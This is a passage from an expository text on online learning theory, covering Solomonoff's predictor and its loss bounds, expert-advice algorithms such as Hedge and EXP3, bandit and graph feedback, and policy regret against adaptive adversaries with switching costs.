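$$\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu} + \sqrt{4E\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu} + \left(\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}\right)^2}$$

more. For the 100-bit environment this is 250 extra errors if $E$ is 100, and about 5,300 if $E$ is 100,000. The excess grows roughly with the square root of $E$, so the ratio of the two error counts approaches one.

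A similar bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1. At each step the predictor makes the guess with the smallest expected loss according to the mixture. It can be worse than the best guess under $\mu$ only to the extent that $\xi$ and $\mu$ disagree, and its expected excess loss is at most the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. That sum is at most $\sqrt{2d_t}$, by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. Since the $d_t$ have a limited total, the excess is largest when they are spread evenly over the steps, and it then comes to $\sqrt{2t\ln(1/w_\mu)}$ after $t$ steps. Poland and Hutter state the result with a slightly larger constant:

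$$\frac{1}{t} L^{\xi}_t \le \frac{1}{t} L^{\mu}_t + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/w_\mu)}{t}},$$

where $L^{\xi}_t$ is the predictor's total expected loss and $L^{\mu}_t$ that of the forecaster who knows the truth.

For the 100-bit environment, the average excess loss per step is at most 0.17 after 10,000 steps and at most 0.017 after a million. Both bounds double for a 400-bit environment, so it takes four times as much data to guarantee the same accuracy when the description is four times as long.

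### Two kinds of guarantee

The Bayesian bound resembles Hedge's bound, with the true distribution in place of the best expert. It assumes that the true distribution is in the hypothesis class. Hedge's bound doesn't need this assumption, but it only limits how much worse the learner does than the best expert.

Poland and Hutter consider expert advice the stronger strategy in one sense, because its guarantee implies a Bayesian one with slightly larger constants. We can turn each hypothesis into an expert that always makes that hypothesis's best guess. If one of the hypotheses is true, its expert is the informed forecaster, and a master algorithm does nearly as well. Against an expert of weight $2^{-100}$, Hedge with a learning rate that isn't tuned to that weight has an average regret of at most 0.25 after 10,000 rounds and 0.025 after a million.

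The reverse implication fails. Suppose the mixture contains only two hypotheses, with equal weight: one gives rain a 90% chance every day and the other gives it 10%. The predictor guesses whichever outcome the mixture considers more likely, and "rain" in a tie. Suppose also that the weather alternates, starting with a dry day. The first forecast is a tie, so the predictor guesses rain and is wrong. The dry day makes the 10% hypothesis nine times as likely as the other, so the predictor guesses dry weather for the second day and is wrong again. The rain on the second day restores the tie, and the cycle repeats. After 10,000 days the predictor has been wrong every day, while someone who always says "rain" has been wrong 5,000 times. Hedge, with "always rain" and "always dry" as its experts, would make at most 5,059 mistakes on average.

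Dominance holds for every sequence, including the one in this example, so the mixture's total log loss never exceeds that of either hypothesis by more than $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For log loss, the Bayes mixture therefore has a guarantee like those in prediction with expert advice, which doesn't require the truth to be in the class. The assumption that the truth is in the class becomes necessary when the predictor turns probabilities into guesses and is judged by some other loss.

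Solomonoff addresses this problem by making the class so large that the assumption is almost harmless. A very short program can generate alternating weather, so the universal mixture would soon predict it. Hutter argues that all valid physical theories are computable, at least in the sense that a computer can calculate their probabilities, and concludes that restricting the class to computable distributions is a very weak assumption.

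The assumption that the truth is computable is even weaker for a finite record, because a program can always contain the whole record. But such a program is about as long as the record, and for a binary record of $t$ symbols the bound on the average excess loss is then about 1.7, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. The guarantee is useful only if the truth also has a description much shorter than the data.

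The two approaches can use the same universal list. In *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, Poland and Hutter (2005) treat every program as an expert and give a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, as in Solomonoff's construction. The resulting master algorithm competes with every computable strategy.

### Why minimizing the next loss is enough

These proofs all assume a passive environment, where the forecasts don't influence the sequence. Every hypothesis assigns a probability to the next symbol whatever the predictor guesses, so each new symbol provides evidence about all the hypotheses at once. The predictor therefore never needs to make a worse guess to gather evidence.

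A wrong guess also doesn't change the rest of the sequence, so the greedy rule is optimal for someone who knows $\mu$. Without knowing $\mu$, a forecaster can use the same rule with $\xi$ instead, because guesses don't affect what the forecaster will know later.

Someone who guesses badly for a year and then learns the true probabilities can from then on predict as well as someone who always knew them. Ryabko and Hutter call environments *value-stable* when past mistakes do little harm later.

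Greedy prediction needs a passive environment, and Hutter adds the condition that the forecaster knows the loss function in advance. For example, a walker who has never been caught in the rain doesn't know how unpleasant it is, and may have to go out without an umbrella once to find out.

The loss also must not depend on earlier actions. Suppose a street vendor sells either umbrellas or sunglasses and pays a fee to change the stock. The vendor has no effect on the weather, but today's choice determines which choice will incur a fee tomorrow, so the vendor has to plan ahead. Hutter left open whether the loss bounds extend to cases like this.

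Passivity also makes it easier to compare a predictor with an expert. Poland and Hutter note that when predictions don't affect the sequence, an expert performs as well on the sequence that actually occurred as it would have if it had been in control throughout. Hutter's AIXI, an agent that uses Solomonoff's mixture to choose actions, lacks this advantage, and Hutter describes its convergence results as much weaker than those for passive prediction.

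### The cost of universality

No program can compute Solomonoff's predictor exactly. A program can approach the mixture's probabilities from below by running more and more hypotheses for longer and longer, but it can't compute how close its estimates are. Hutter lists practical substitutes, including Lempel–Ziv data compression, which also finds short descriptions by exploiting repetition.

The forecaster can instead use a smaller class, since the dominance argument works for any countable one. Similar bounds hold for some classes with a continuous parameter. If each day is rainy with the same unknown probability, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the mixture gives Laplace's rule of succession, which forecasts rain with probability $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ rainy days out of $n$. The total relative entropy now grows without limit, but it is at most $\ln(n+1)$,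 which is 9.2 after 10,000 days. The average excess loss is then at most 0.06.

A predictor that uses a smaller class of hypotheses is easier to compute and often learns faster, but its guarantee doesn't cover data sources outside that class. Rathmanner and Hutter advise choosing the smallest class that contains the truth. This advice is sound for a coin of unknown bias, but hard to follow when nothing is known about what produces the data.

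Description lengths also depend on the *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs the programs. One machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes any complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. This change has no effect in the long run, but it can matter for many steps. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, a 100-bit environment may need up to 1,100 bits on the new machine, and the bound on the average excess loss after 10,000 steps rises from 0.17 to 0.55.

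Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the choice of machine matters little if the machine is natural. But nobody has settled what "natural" means, and Hutter calls this the most important open problem in universal induction and probably the hardest. A contrived machine can give any sequence a one-bit program, so the weights favor simplicity only if the choice of machine is restricted.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

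Even an ideal predictor can't succeed on every sequence. As in the weather example, an adversary can make any deterministic rule for predicting zeros and ones wrong every time by choosing the opposite of each prediction. An adversary who knows the rule can write out the whole sequence before the first prediction, so the environment doesn't need to react. If the rule randomizes, the adversary can write down the symbol the rule is less likely to predict at each step, making it wrong at least half the time on average.

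If a prediction rule is computable, a program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction, so the sequence that defeats the rule is also computable. A rule with a 1,000-bit program mispredicts every bit of some sequence whose program is slightly longer, while Solomonoff's predictor makes only about 1,000 mistakes on that sequence. So no computable predictor can succeed on all computable sequences. Solomonoff's predictor succeeds on all of them only because it is incomputable, and the sequence that defeats it is incomputable too.

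Enlarging the list to include every sequence would not help. The weights sum to at most 1, so at most ten sequences can have a weight of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Only countably many can therefore have positive weight. The set of all infinite sequences is uncountable, meaning no numbered list can contain them all, so almost all of them must have weight zero. For these, the bound $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite.

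The no-free-lunch theorems imply that if every binary sequence of a given length is equally likely, the next symbol is a fair coin toss whatever came before, so every predictor is wrong half the time on average. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that this assumption is absurd for the real world, where nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks that every color is equally likely for the next one. They acknowledge Hume's objection that using past regularity to justify expecting more of it is circular. The error bounds don't resolve that objection because they assume that the truth is computable.

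*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the predictor as *Pareto optimal* within the class of computable distributions, meaning that any predictor that does better in one environment must do worse in another.

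## What an agent does not see, and the cost of exploring

A doctor who gives a patient one drug sees how the patient does, but never learns how the patient would have done on the other. Hedge needs the loss of every expert in every round, so a learner in the doctor's position can't run it.

### Losses that belong to a different history

Even when a reactive environment reveals the losses of the actions the agent did not take, they can be useless. Poland and Hutter give an example with two experts, one who always recommends action 0 and one who always recommends action 1. Both actions have a loss of 0 as long as the agent sticks to its first choice. Once the agent switches, both have a loss of 1 in every later round.

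Suppose the agent starts with action 0, and a truthful report after the second round shows that expert 1 would have had no loss. But that figure is for an agent that started with action 1. Following expert 1 now, after starting with action 0, would trigger the permanent loss. Similarly, a chess player twenty moves into a game learns little about the current position from hearing that someone else won with a different opening.

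A reported loss is valid for an expert only if that expert's choices would have produced the agent's history. The agent could track which experts meet this condition, but Poland and Hutter consider this potentially demanding. Their agent uses only the loss of the expert it followed, so it has bandit feedback even if the environment reports more.

### A lock with a million codes

Suppose a forecaster guesses the digits of an unknown string of twenty zeros and ones, sees each digit after guessing it, and has one expert for each of the $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible strings. The forecaster makes at most 20 mistakes, and 10 on average if the string is random. The halving rule gives the same limit, $\log_2 2^{20} = 20$, for any list of $2^{20}$ experts that includes a perfect one, even if the sequence never ends.

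Now suppose the string is the code to a lock. The agent enters all twenty digits, and the lock either opens or stays shut. Wrong codes do no harm, and the agent can try as often as it likes. If all codes are equally likely, the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or six days at one per second. No method is faster, because a failed attempt rules out only the code that the agent entered.

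The forecaster gains one bit of information from each digit of a random string, while the agent gains about 1.4 millionths of a bit from its first failure. The list of experts is the same in both problems, and only the feedback differs. If the lock showed the correct code after each failure, the agent would fail at most once.

### Estimating losses from a sample

With bandit feedback, a master algorithm must sometimes follow experts that look bad. An expert that did poorly in its only trial may still be the best on the list, and the master can't learn this without trying it again. *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) addresses this with an algorithm called Follow or Explore. In each round, the master explores with a small probability $\gamma$ by picking one of the $N$ experts at random. Otherwise it follows an expert that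 has done well so far.

The master still ends up with far more data on its favorites than on the others. If it just added up the losses it saw, an expert that it followed a thousand times would look worse than one that it followed twice. It therefore divides each observed loss by the probability of having observed it. If the master follows expert $i$ with probability $p_{t,i}$ in round $t$, its *importance-weighted loss estimate* is

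$$\hat\ell_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \ell_{t,i}/p_{t,i} & \text{if the master follows expert } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Pollsters make the same correction when they have interviewed too few people from some group. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its expected value is the true loss:

$$p_{t,i}\cdot\frac{\ell_{t,i}}{p_{t,i}} + (1-p_{t,i})\cdot 0 = \ell_{t,i}.$$

This holds for every expert, including those that the master ignored in that round, as long as each had some chance of being picked.

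The estimate has a high variance, $\ell_{t,i}^2(1/p_{t,i}-1)$. For example, suppose the master follows an expert with probability 1%, and the expert's loss is 0.5 in every round. The estimate is 50 in about one round in a hundred and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is about 5, ten times the loss itself. Averaged over 10,000 rounds, the estimate still has a standard deviation of about 0.05, while a master with full information could compute the average loss exactly.

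### EXP3

*EXP3*, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, runs Hedge on these estimates. The original version also explored at random, but Gilles Stoltz noticed in 2005 that the bound on expected regret holds without this. An expert's estimated total loss rises only when the master follows it, so experts the master neglects gradually gain weight relative to the others.

Hedge's proof relied on losses between 0 and 1, whose variance is at most $1/4$. An estimate can be as large as $1/p_{t,i}$, so that step fails. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses the inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ instead, which holds for all $x \ge 0$. The total weight $W_t$ then satisfies

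$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \le -\eta\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\hat\ell_{t,i} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\hat\ell_{t,i}^{\,2}.$$

The last sum looks dangerous because $\hat\ell_{t,i}^{\,2}$ can be enormous for an expert that the master rarely follows. But the expected value of $\hat\ell_{t,i}^{\,2}$ is at most $1/p_{t,i}$, and the sum multiplies it by $p_{t,i}$. The two cancel, so each expert contributes at most 1 and the whole sum is at most $N$ on average. The rest of the proof goes through as before, and the expected regret is at most

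$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta N T}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad \sqrt{2NT\ln N}$$

with the best learning rate. For 16 experts and 10,000 rounds this is 942, eight times Hedge's 118. The missing feedback accounts for a factor of $\sqrt{16} = 4$, and the looser inequality for the remaining factor of 2.

This guarantee covers only the average over the master's random choices. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) points out that the variance of the estimates makes EXP3 unsuitable if a single run has to go well. The variant EXP3.P explores at random and adds a bonus to the estimated rewards of experts it has seldom followed. Its regret is at most $5.15\sqrt{NT\ln(N/\delta)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. In the running example, however, this bound is about 5,600 at 99% confidence, more than half the largest possible loss.

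### Why bandit feedback must cost more

The proof of the lower bound for bandits considers experts who are each right half the time, except for one who is slightly better. With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, an agent that treats them equally follows each one 625 times. If the better expert is right 52% of the time, it makes 12.5 more correct predictions than the others on average in those 625 rounds. But each expert's count has a standard deviation of about 12.5, so the agent can't reliably tell which expert is better. With full information, the agent would see all 10,000 results for each expert, and the average advantage would be 200 correct predictions, against a standard deviation of about 50.

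Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use this construction to prove that every bandit learner has a regret of at least $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{NT}$ in the worst case. This bound is 20 in the running example, but a sharper inequality in their proof gives 88. The table compares this sharper bound with the two upper bounds, all for 10,000 rounds.

| Experts | Hedge, full information: at most | Any learner, bandit feedback: at least | EXP3, bandit feedback: at most |
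|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 118 | 88 | 942 |
| 32 | 132 | 133 | 1,489 |
| 256 | 167 | 396 | 5,328 |

These bounds alone prove that bandit feedback is harder when there are at least 32 experts, because every bandit learner's worst-case regret then exceeds Hedge's, but they don't settle the question for 16. Most of the gap between EXP3 and the lower bound in the table is a constant factor of about 6, and the rest is a factor of $\sqrt{\ln N}$. Another algorithm, Tsallis-INF, removes the logarithmic factor, so the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{NT}$.

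### What a long list costs

Hedge can handle a million experts because its regret depends on $\ln N$, or on $\ln(1/w)$ for an expert of prior weight $w$. With bandit feedback and equal weights, the regret grows with $\sqrt N = \sqrt{1/w}$, so the number of rounds needed to bring the average regret down to a given level is proportional to $1/w$ itself.

Poland and Hutter consider a good strategy that takes 500 bits to write down and so has a weight $w$ of $2^{-500}$. With full information, the weight enters the regret bound through $\ln(1/w)$, which is about 347. Follow or Explore's regret bound instead contains the term $(1/w)^{11}$, which is $2^{5500}$. The exponent 11 comes from their method of proof and may be far too high, but even an exponent of 1/2 would give a number with 76 digits. They conclude that such bounds matter in practice only for small lists of equally weighted experts.

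Better analysis can't remove the problem. Among $2^{500}$ equally weighted experts, Hedge brings its average regret down to 0.01 within 1.7 million rounds. By the $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{NT}$ bound, a bandit learner may need $25 \times 2^{500}$ rounds to do the same. Poland and Hutter state without proof that a penalty exponentially larger than $\ln(1/w)$ is unavoidable in general. A lock with a 500-bit code shows why. One expert recommends the correct code, but the agent needs about $2^{499}$ attempts on average to find out which expert it is.

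### Many experts, few actions

Following one expert often reveals something about the others, although everything above assumes that it doesn't. Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs for each of 10,000 patients, and has a million rules that each recommend one of the drugs based on the patient's records. When the doctor gives drug A and sees the result, she can score every rule that recommended A for this patient.

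*EXP4* uses this structure. It gives each action a probability equal to the total weight of the experts recommending it, and adds the estimated loss to the total of each of those experts. In the proof, the number of actions $K$ replaces the factor $N$ under the square root, so the regret is at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln N}$. For the doctor, this bound is 743. *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023) notes that a bandit algorithm that treats every expert as a separate option has a bound of order $\sqrt{NT}$. Here that would be 100,000, which is uninformative because there are only 10,000 patients.

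*A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) proves that the optimal regret with $K$ actions, $N$ experts and $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$, matching an upper bound from 2014. In the proof, an adversary splits the experts into about $K/2$ groups, each with its own two actions, and makes one expert in one group slightly better than chance. Exactly one of a group's two actions is right in each round, so trying either one shows which experts in that group were right. It reveals nothing about the other groups, so the learner has to examine them one after another. The factor $K$ in the bound therefore comes from the number of groups, while the size of each group contributes only the logarithm.

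If the agent entered the code one digit at a time, with two actions per step, EXP4's regret bound would still hold, but it would not ensure that the agent opens the lock. The last digit opens the lock only if the previous nineteen are right. After a wrong digit, both actions fail at every remaining step of that attempt, so the agent can have almost no external regret without ever opening the lock.

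### Losses that add up

Suppose instead that the lock showed how many digits of each attempt were correct. The agent could enter twenty zeros, then change one digit at a time and see whether the count went up or down. After 19 changes it would know 19 digits and could work out the last digit from the first count, so it would open the lock by the 21st attempt.

The loss is now the share of wrong digits, which is a sum with one term per digit. *Linear bandits* generalize this to actions that are lists of $d$ numbers, where the loss is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. For example, the time a driver's route through a city takes is the sum of the delays on its streets. According to *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* (2026), the optimal regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, even when there are very many actions.

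For a finite set of actions $\mathcal A$, *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial $m$-Set Bandits* (2026) cites a bound of order $\sqrt{dT\ln|\mathcal A|}$, which again depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm. For the million codes and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,700, up to a constant factor, compared with 102,400 if each code were treated as a separate action.

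An algorithm with low regret may still be too slow if it keeps a weight for every route. The perturbed-leader algorithm avoids this because it only needs a routine that finds the best action for given weights, such as a shortest-path program. For general action sets, earlier versions had regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and the 2026 version is the first to achieve order $\sqrt T$.

### Seeing the neighbors

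Choosing one action can also reveal the losses of some others. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi mention online advertising, where a user who clicks on one advertisement would plausibly have clicked on similar ones. A *feedback graph* records which actions reveal which losses. The learner can use the same estimate as before, but it divides by the probability of *seeing* an action's loss, which may be much higher than the probability of choosing that action.

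The regret then depends on the graph's *independence number* $\alpha$, the size of the largest set of actions in which none reveals another's loss. If every action reveals at least its own loss, the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{\alpha T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The value of $\alpha$ is 1 with full information and $N$ with pure bandit feedback. If sixteen advertisements fall into four groups of similar ones, $\alpha$ is 4, and the regret is about half what it would be without the extra feedback.

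*Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces $T$ in this bound with the total loss $L^*$ of the best action, which may be much smaller. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{\alpha L^*} + \alpha$, again up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm chooses an action less often if its loss is hard to observe. This also changes the chances of observing other losses, so the algorithm has to solve for the probabilities of all the actions together.

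Feedback can also be worse than in a bandit problem. Suppose a factory has 16 machine settings and learns how they would have performed on an item only by sending it to a laboratory, which costs 1. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) quotes an earlier result that bounds the regret by $m + T\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$ for $N$ settings, $T$ items and $m$ tests. For 10,000 items, about 520 tests minimize this bound, which is then about 1,550. In general, regret in such problems grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. If no action reveals the loss of some action, regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

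All of these rates are for oblivious adversaries. Feng and Loh proved that if the adversary remembers even one previous action, the policy regret can be of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, even with full information. In their construction, each round's loss is the hidden loss of the previous action, plus 1 if the agent has just switched actions. The agent learns the loss that every current action would have given, but all of these include the hidden loss of the same previous action, so it never sees the hidden loss of an action it didn't take.

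## How regret changes meaning when the environment reacts

External regret compares a learner's performance with that of the best fixed expert, assuming the opponent's moves would have stayed the same. Policy regret also accounts for how the opponent would have responded to that expert. When the environment reacts, a learner can have low regret by one measure and high regret by the other.

### The two definitions

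Let $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ again be the loss in round $t$, which may depend on all the learner's actions so far. The simplest experts to compare with are those that recommend one action $y$ in every round. The learner's external regret over $T$ rounds is then

$$\max_y\; \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T \Big(f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a_t) - f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y)\Big)\right],$$

where the expectation is over the learner's random choices. Its policy regret is

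$$\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

The two formulas differ only in the past moves the adversary reacts to. In the first, the competitor plays $y$ in round $t$ after the learner's actual history, while in the second it has played $y$ in every round so far. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that the first situation can't occur over a whole game, since the competitor would have to play $y$ in every round while the adversary kept reacting to the learner's moves.

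Against an oblivious adversary, $f_t$ depends only on the current action, so $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y)$ and $f_t(y,\dots,y)$ both equal $f_t(y)$. Standard regret and policy regret are therefore equal, and any bound on standard regret against an oblivious adversary also bounds policy regret.

### Tit-for-tat, scored both ways

Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 103 points and always cooperating earns 300. The defector's policy regret is therefore 197. Its external regret is zero, because always cooperating would have earned only 3 points against the moves tit-for-tat played in response to the defector.

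Suppose a learner always cooperates and the opponent cooperates in all 100 rounds. Defecting against those same moves would have earned 400 instead of 300, so the learner's external regret is 100. But when the opponent can respond to the learner's actions, no constant action does better than always cooperating.

| Learner | Points | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 103 | 0 | 197 |
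| Always cooperates | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Hedge, tuned for 100 rounds | 127 | 12 | 173 |

Hedge ends up near the top row. Within a round, defecting always earns one point more than cooperating, so Hedge lowers the weight on cooperation each round. After 50 rounds, it cooperates with probability 5%. Its external regret is 12 points, well below the guaranteed maximum of 24.

Any other algorithm with low external regret would also defect in nearly every round, because external regret in this game is exactly the number of rounds in which the learner cooperates.

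A learner can also lower its external regret by making the alternatives look worse, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out. Suppose that some action provokes the adversary into giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action forever has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, but it has almost no external regret because no other action would have done better in those rounds.

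### An adversary that never forgets

Policy regret is a more sensible measure when the environment reacts, but no learner can keep it low against every adaptive adversary. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an adversary that reacts only to the learner's first action.

Any learner has some action $y$ that it chooses in round 1 with probability $p > 0$. The adversary gives every action a loss of 0 in round 1. From round 2 on, it gives every action a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was $y$, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is $p(T-1)$. Playing any other action in every round would have incurred no loss, so the policy regret is also $p(T-1)$.

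With $K$ actions, the learner must choose at least one of them with probability $1/K$ or more in round 1. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the adversary can therefore force a policy regret of about 5,000. The external regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round.

Full information doesn't help, because it would only show the learner that all the current losses are equal. A cleverer algorithm doesn't help either, because the learner has no evidence when it makes its first choice. A positive result needs an assumption that rules out such traps, for example that the environment is *recoverable*, meaning that the best long-run average reward stays attainable after any finite history.

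Published bounds of order $\sqrt T$ for EXP3 against adaptive adversaries do not contradict this theorem, because they concern external regret. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) warn in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that readers easily misunderstand these bounds.

### Playing in blocks

In most reactive environments, an action affects the losses for only a limited time. An adversary has a *memory of size $m$* if its loss function in round $t$ depends only on the current action and the $m$ actions before it. An oblivious adversary has a memory of size 0, and tit-for-tat has a memory of size 1. The adversary with the permanent grudge has unlimited memory.

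Against a bounded memory, Arora, Dekel and Tewari offer a simple repair that works with any bandit algorithm. The learner divides the $T$ rounds into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$. At the start of each block it asks the algorithm for an action and plays that action throughout the block. It then reports the average loss to the algorithm, as if the block had been a single round. (De Farias and Megiddo's Strategic Experts Algorithm also keeps to each choice for a stretch of rounds.)

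Suppose the original algorithm's external regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, even against an adaptive adversary. The proof compares the learner's loss with that of a constant action $y$ in two steps.

First, we compare the learner with a competitor that plays $y$ throughout each block, but starts every block from the history the learner actually produced. The algorithm treats each block as a single round, so its guarantee bounds the regret against this competitor by $R(T/\tau)$, measured in block-average losses. Each block contains $\tau$ actual rounds, so the regret in total loss is at most $\tau R(T/\tau)$.

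The second step is to compare the imaginary competitor with one that really played $y$ from the start. In the first $m$ rounds of a block, the adversary may still remember what the learner did in the previous block, so the two losses can differ by up to 1 per round. After that, the adversary remembers only $y$, so the losses are identical. The difference is at most $m$ per block, or $mT/\tau$ over all $T/\tau$ blocks.

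Adding the two steps gives

$$\text{policy regret} \le \tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{mT}{\tau},$$

plus at most $\tau$ if the last block is incomplete. Longer blocks give the algorithm fewer rounds to learn from, while shorter ones give the adversary more occasions to react to an old action. If $R(J)$ is of order $J^q$, the first term is of order $T^q\tau^{1-q}$. Blocks of length $\tau = T^{(1-q)/(2-q)}$ balance the two terms, and both are then of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$. For EXP3, $q$ is $1/2$, the block length is $T^{1/3}$ and the policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$.

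For a million rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, this means 10,000 blocks of 100 rounds. EXP3 with two actions has an external regret of at most 167 over 10,000 rounds, so the first term is about 100 × 167 = 16,700. The second term is 10,000, which brings the bound to about 26,700 units of loss, or 0.027 per round. The learner therefore earns at least 2.89 million points on average, compared with 3 million for constant cooperation and 1,000,003 for constant defection. The bound would rise to 105,000 with blocks of 10 rounds and to 54,000 with blocks of 1,000.

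Arora, Dekel and Tewari left open whether plain EXP3 might do as well without the blocks. It doesn't do as well against tit-for-tat. Over a million rounds, EXP3's external regret is at most 1,665 units of loss. Each cooperation adds a quarter of a unit to that regret, so EXP3 cooperates fewer than 7,000 times on average and earns little more than a million points.

The learner doesn't need to know $m$, but knowing it helps in choosing the block length. If the adversary remembers ten actions, the bound rises to about 117,000 with blocks of 100 but is 57,000 with blocks of 500. A learner that knows $m$ can also leave the first $m$ losses of each block out of the average. The remaining losses don't depend on earlier blocks, so the underlying algorithm needs a guarantee only against oblivious adversaries.

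The comparison can include competitors that change their action up to $s$ times if the original algorithm has a guarantee against such competitors. Each change affects at most one block, so it adds at most $\tau$ to the bound. The best policy against tit-for-tat over a known number of rounds is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, so it is a competitor with $s=1$.

Merhav and colleagues obtained the $T^{2/3}$ rate in 2002 for one algorithm with full information. The block method gives the same rate with less feedback, and its proof is shorter.

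### What it costs to switch

In 2012 nobody knew whether $T^{2/3}$ was the best possible rate. The answer came from studying a mild kind of reaction, in which an otherwise oblivious adversary adds 1 to the loss whenever the learner changes its action, much as an investor pays a commission on each trade. This adversary has a memory of size 1 because, of the learner's past actions, only the most recent affects the current loss.

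With full information, switching costs don't change the rate at which regret grows. If the perturbed leader draws its noise once and keeps it, it switches only when another expert overtakes the current leader. With exponential noise, the chance of this is at most the learning rate $\eta$ in each round. With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, it switches at most 167 times on average. Reusing the noise is safe because the losses, apart from the switching cost, are oblivious. Kalai and Vempala's Follow the Lazy Leader, a variant, keeps both the regret and the number of switches to order $\sqrt T$.

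With bandit feedback, the learner has to switch actions to learn. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir prove this with two actions. The loss of one follows a random walk, and the loss of the other follows the same walk, shifted up or down by $T^{-1/3}$. While the learner stays with one action, it sees a random walk that looks the same whether that action is better or worse. It gets evidence only when it switches and compares the losses just before and after.

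Each comparison is noisy because the walk has also taken a step. For a million rounds, the shift is 0.01 and a typical step is 1, so the learner needs on the order of 10,000 switches to tell which action is better. If it makes them, it incurs about 10,000 in switching costs. If it doesn't, it risks losing 0.01 in each of a million rounds, which also adds up to 10,000. Over $T$ rounds, both amounts are of order $T^{2/3}$.

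But a random walk drifts out of any fixed range, and here the losses could grow to the order of $\sqrt T$. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) gives a construction that keeps the losses between 0 and 1, in which each round's value is the value of an earlier round plus fresh noise. The earlier round's number is the current round's number with the last 1 in its binary form changed to a 0. For example, the value of round 180 (10110100 in binary) builds on that of round 176 (10110000).

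Every value is then a sum of at most about $\log_2 T$ noise terms, so it doesn't drift far. Each switch gives the learner only about $\log_2 T$ informative comparisons. If the losses were independent, the learner could play one action for a long time, switch once, and compare the averages.

Dekel and colleagues' lower bound for $K$ actions is $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(100\log_2 T)$, which is only about 6 for two actions and a million rounds. The ordinary bandit bound of $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{KT}$ is then about 71, and it stays larger for more than a hundred trillion rounds. The result describes how regret grows in the long run and doesn't help estimate its size in a game of ordinary length.

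The same paper also shows that when switching actions carries no penalty, any algorithm whose ordinary regret is of order $\sqrt T$, such as EXP3, can face losses that make it switch in a constant fraction of all rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

A logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds remained until Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, determined the optimal rate up to a constant. For $K$ actions and $T$ rounds it is

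$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)},$$

unless this exceeds $T$. Playing one action throughout each block is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's learner switches at random moments within a block, at most four times, and gives more weight to the losses it observes near a switch, where the two actions are easiest to compare. For two actions and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5.6, though differences in the constants could cancel this gain.

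### Memory is harder than switching

An algorithm with full information can handle switching costs without worsening its regret rate, but Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir show that this doesn't extend to every adversary that remembers two actions. They construct a counterexample by taking the bandit game with switching costs and delaying each loss by one round. Both actions then have the same loss in any given round, and that loss depends only on the learner's earlier actions. Seeing the losses of both actions therefore gives the learner no more information than it would have in the bandit game.

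Their losses again do not stay within a fixed range. Feng and Loh's construction removes both limitations, since it needs a memory of only one action and its losses stay bounded. The optimal rates are then as follows, up to logarithmic factors.

| Adversary | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Oblivious, plus a cost for switching | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
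| Memory of fixed size, at least 1 | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Unlimited memory | $T$ | $T$ |

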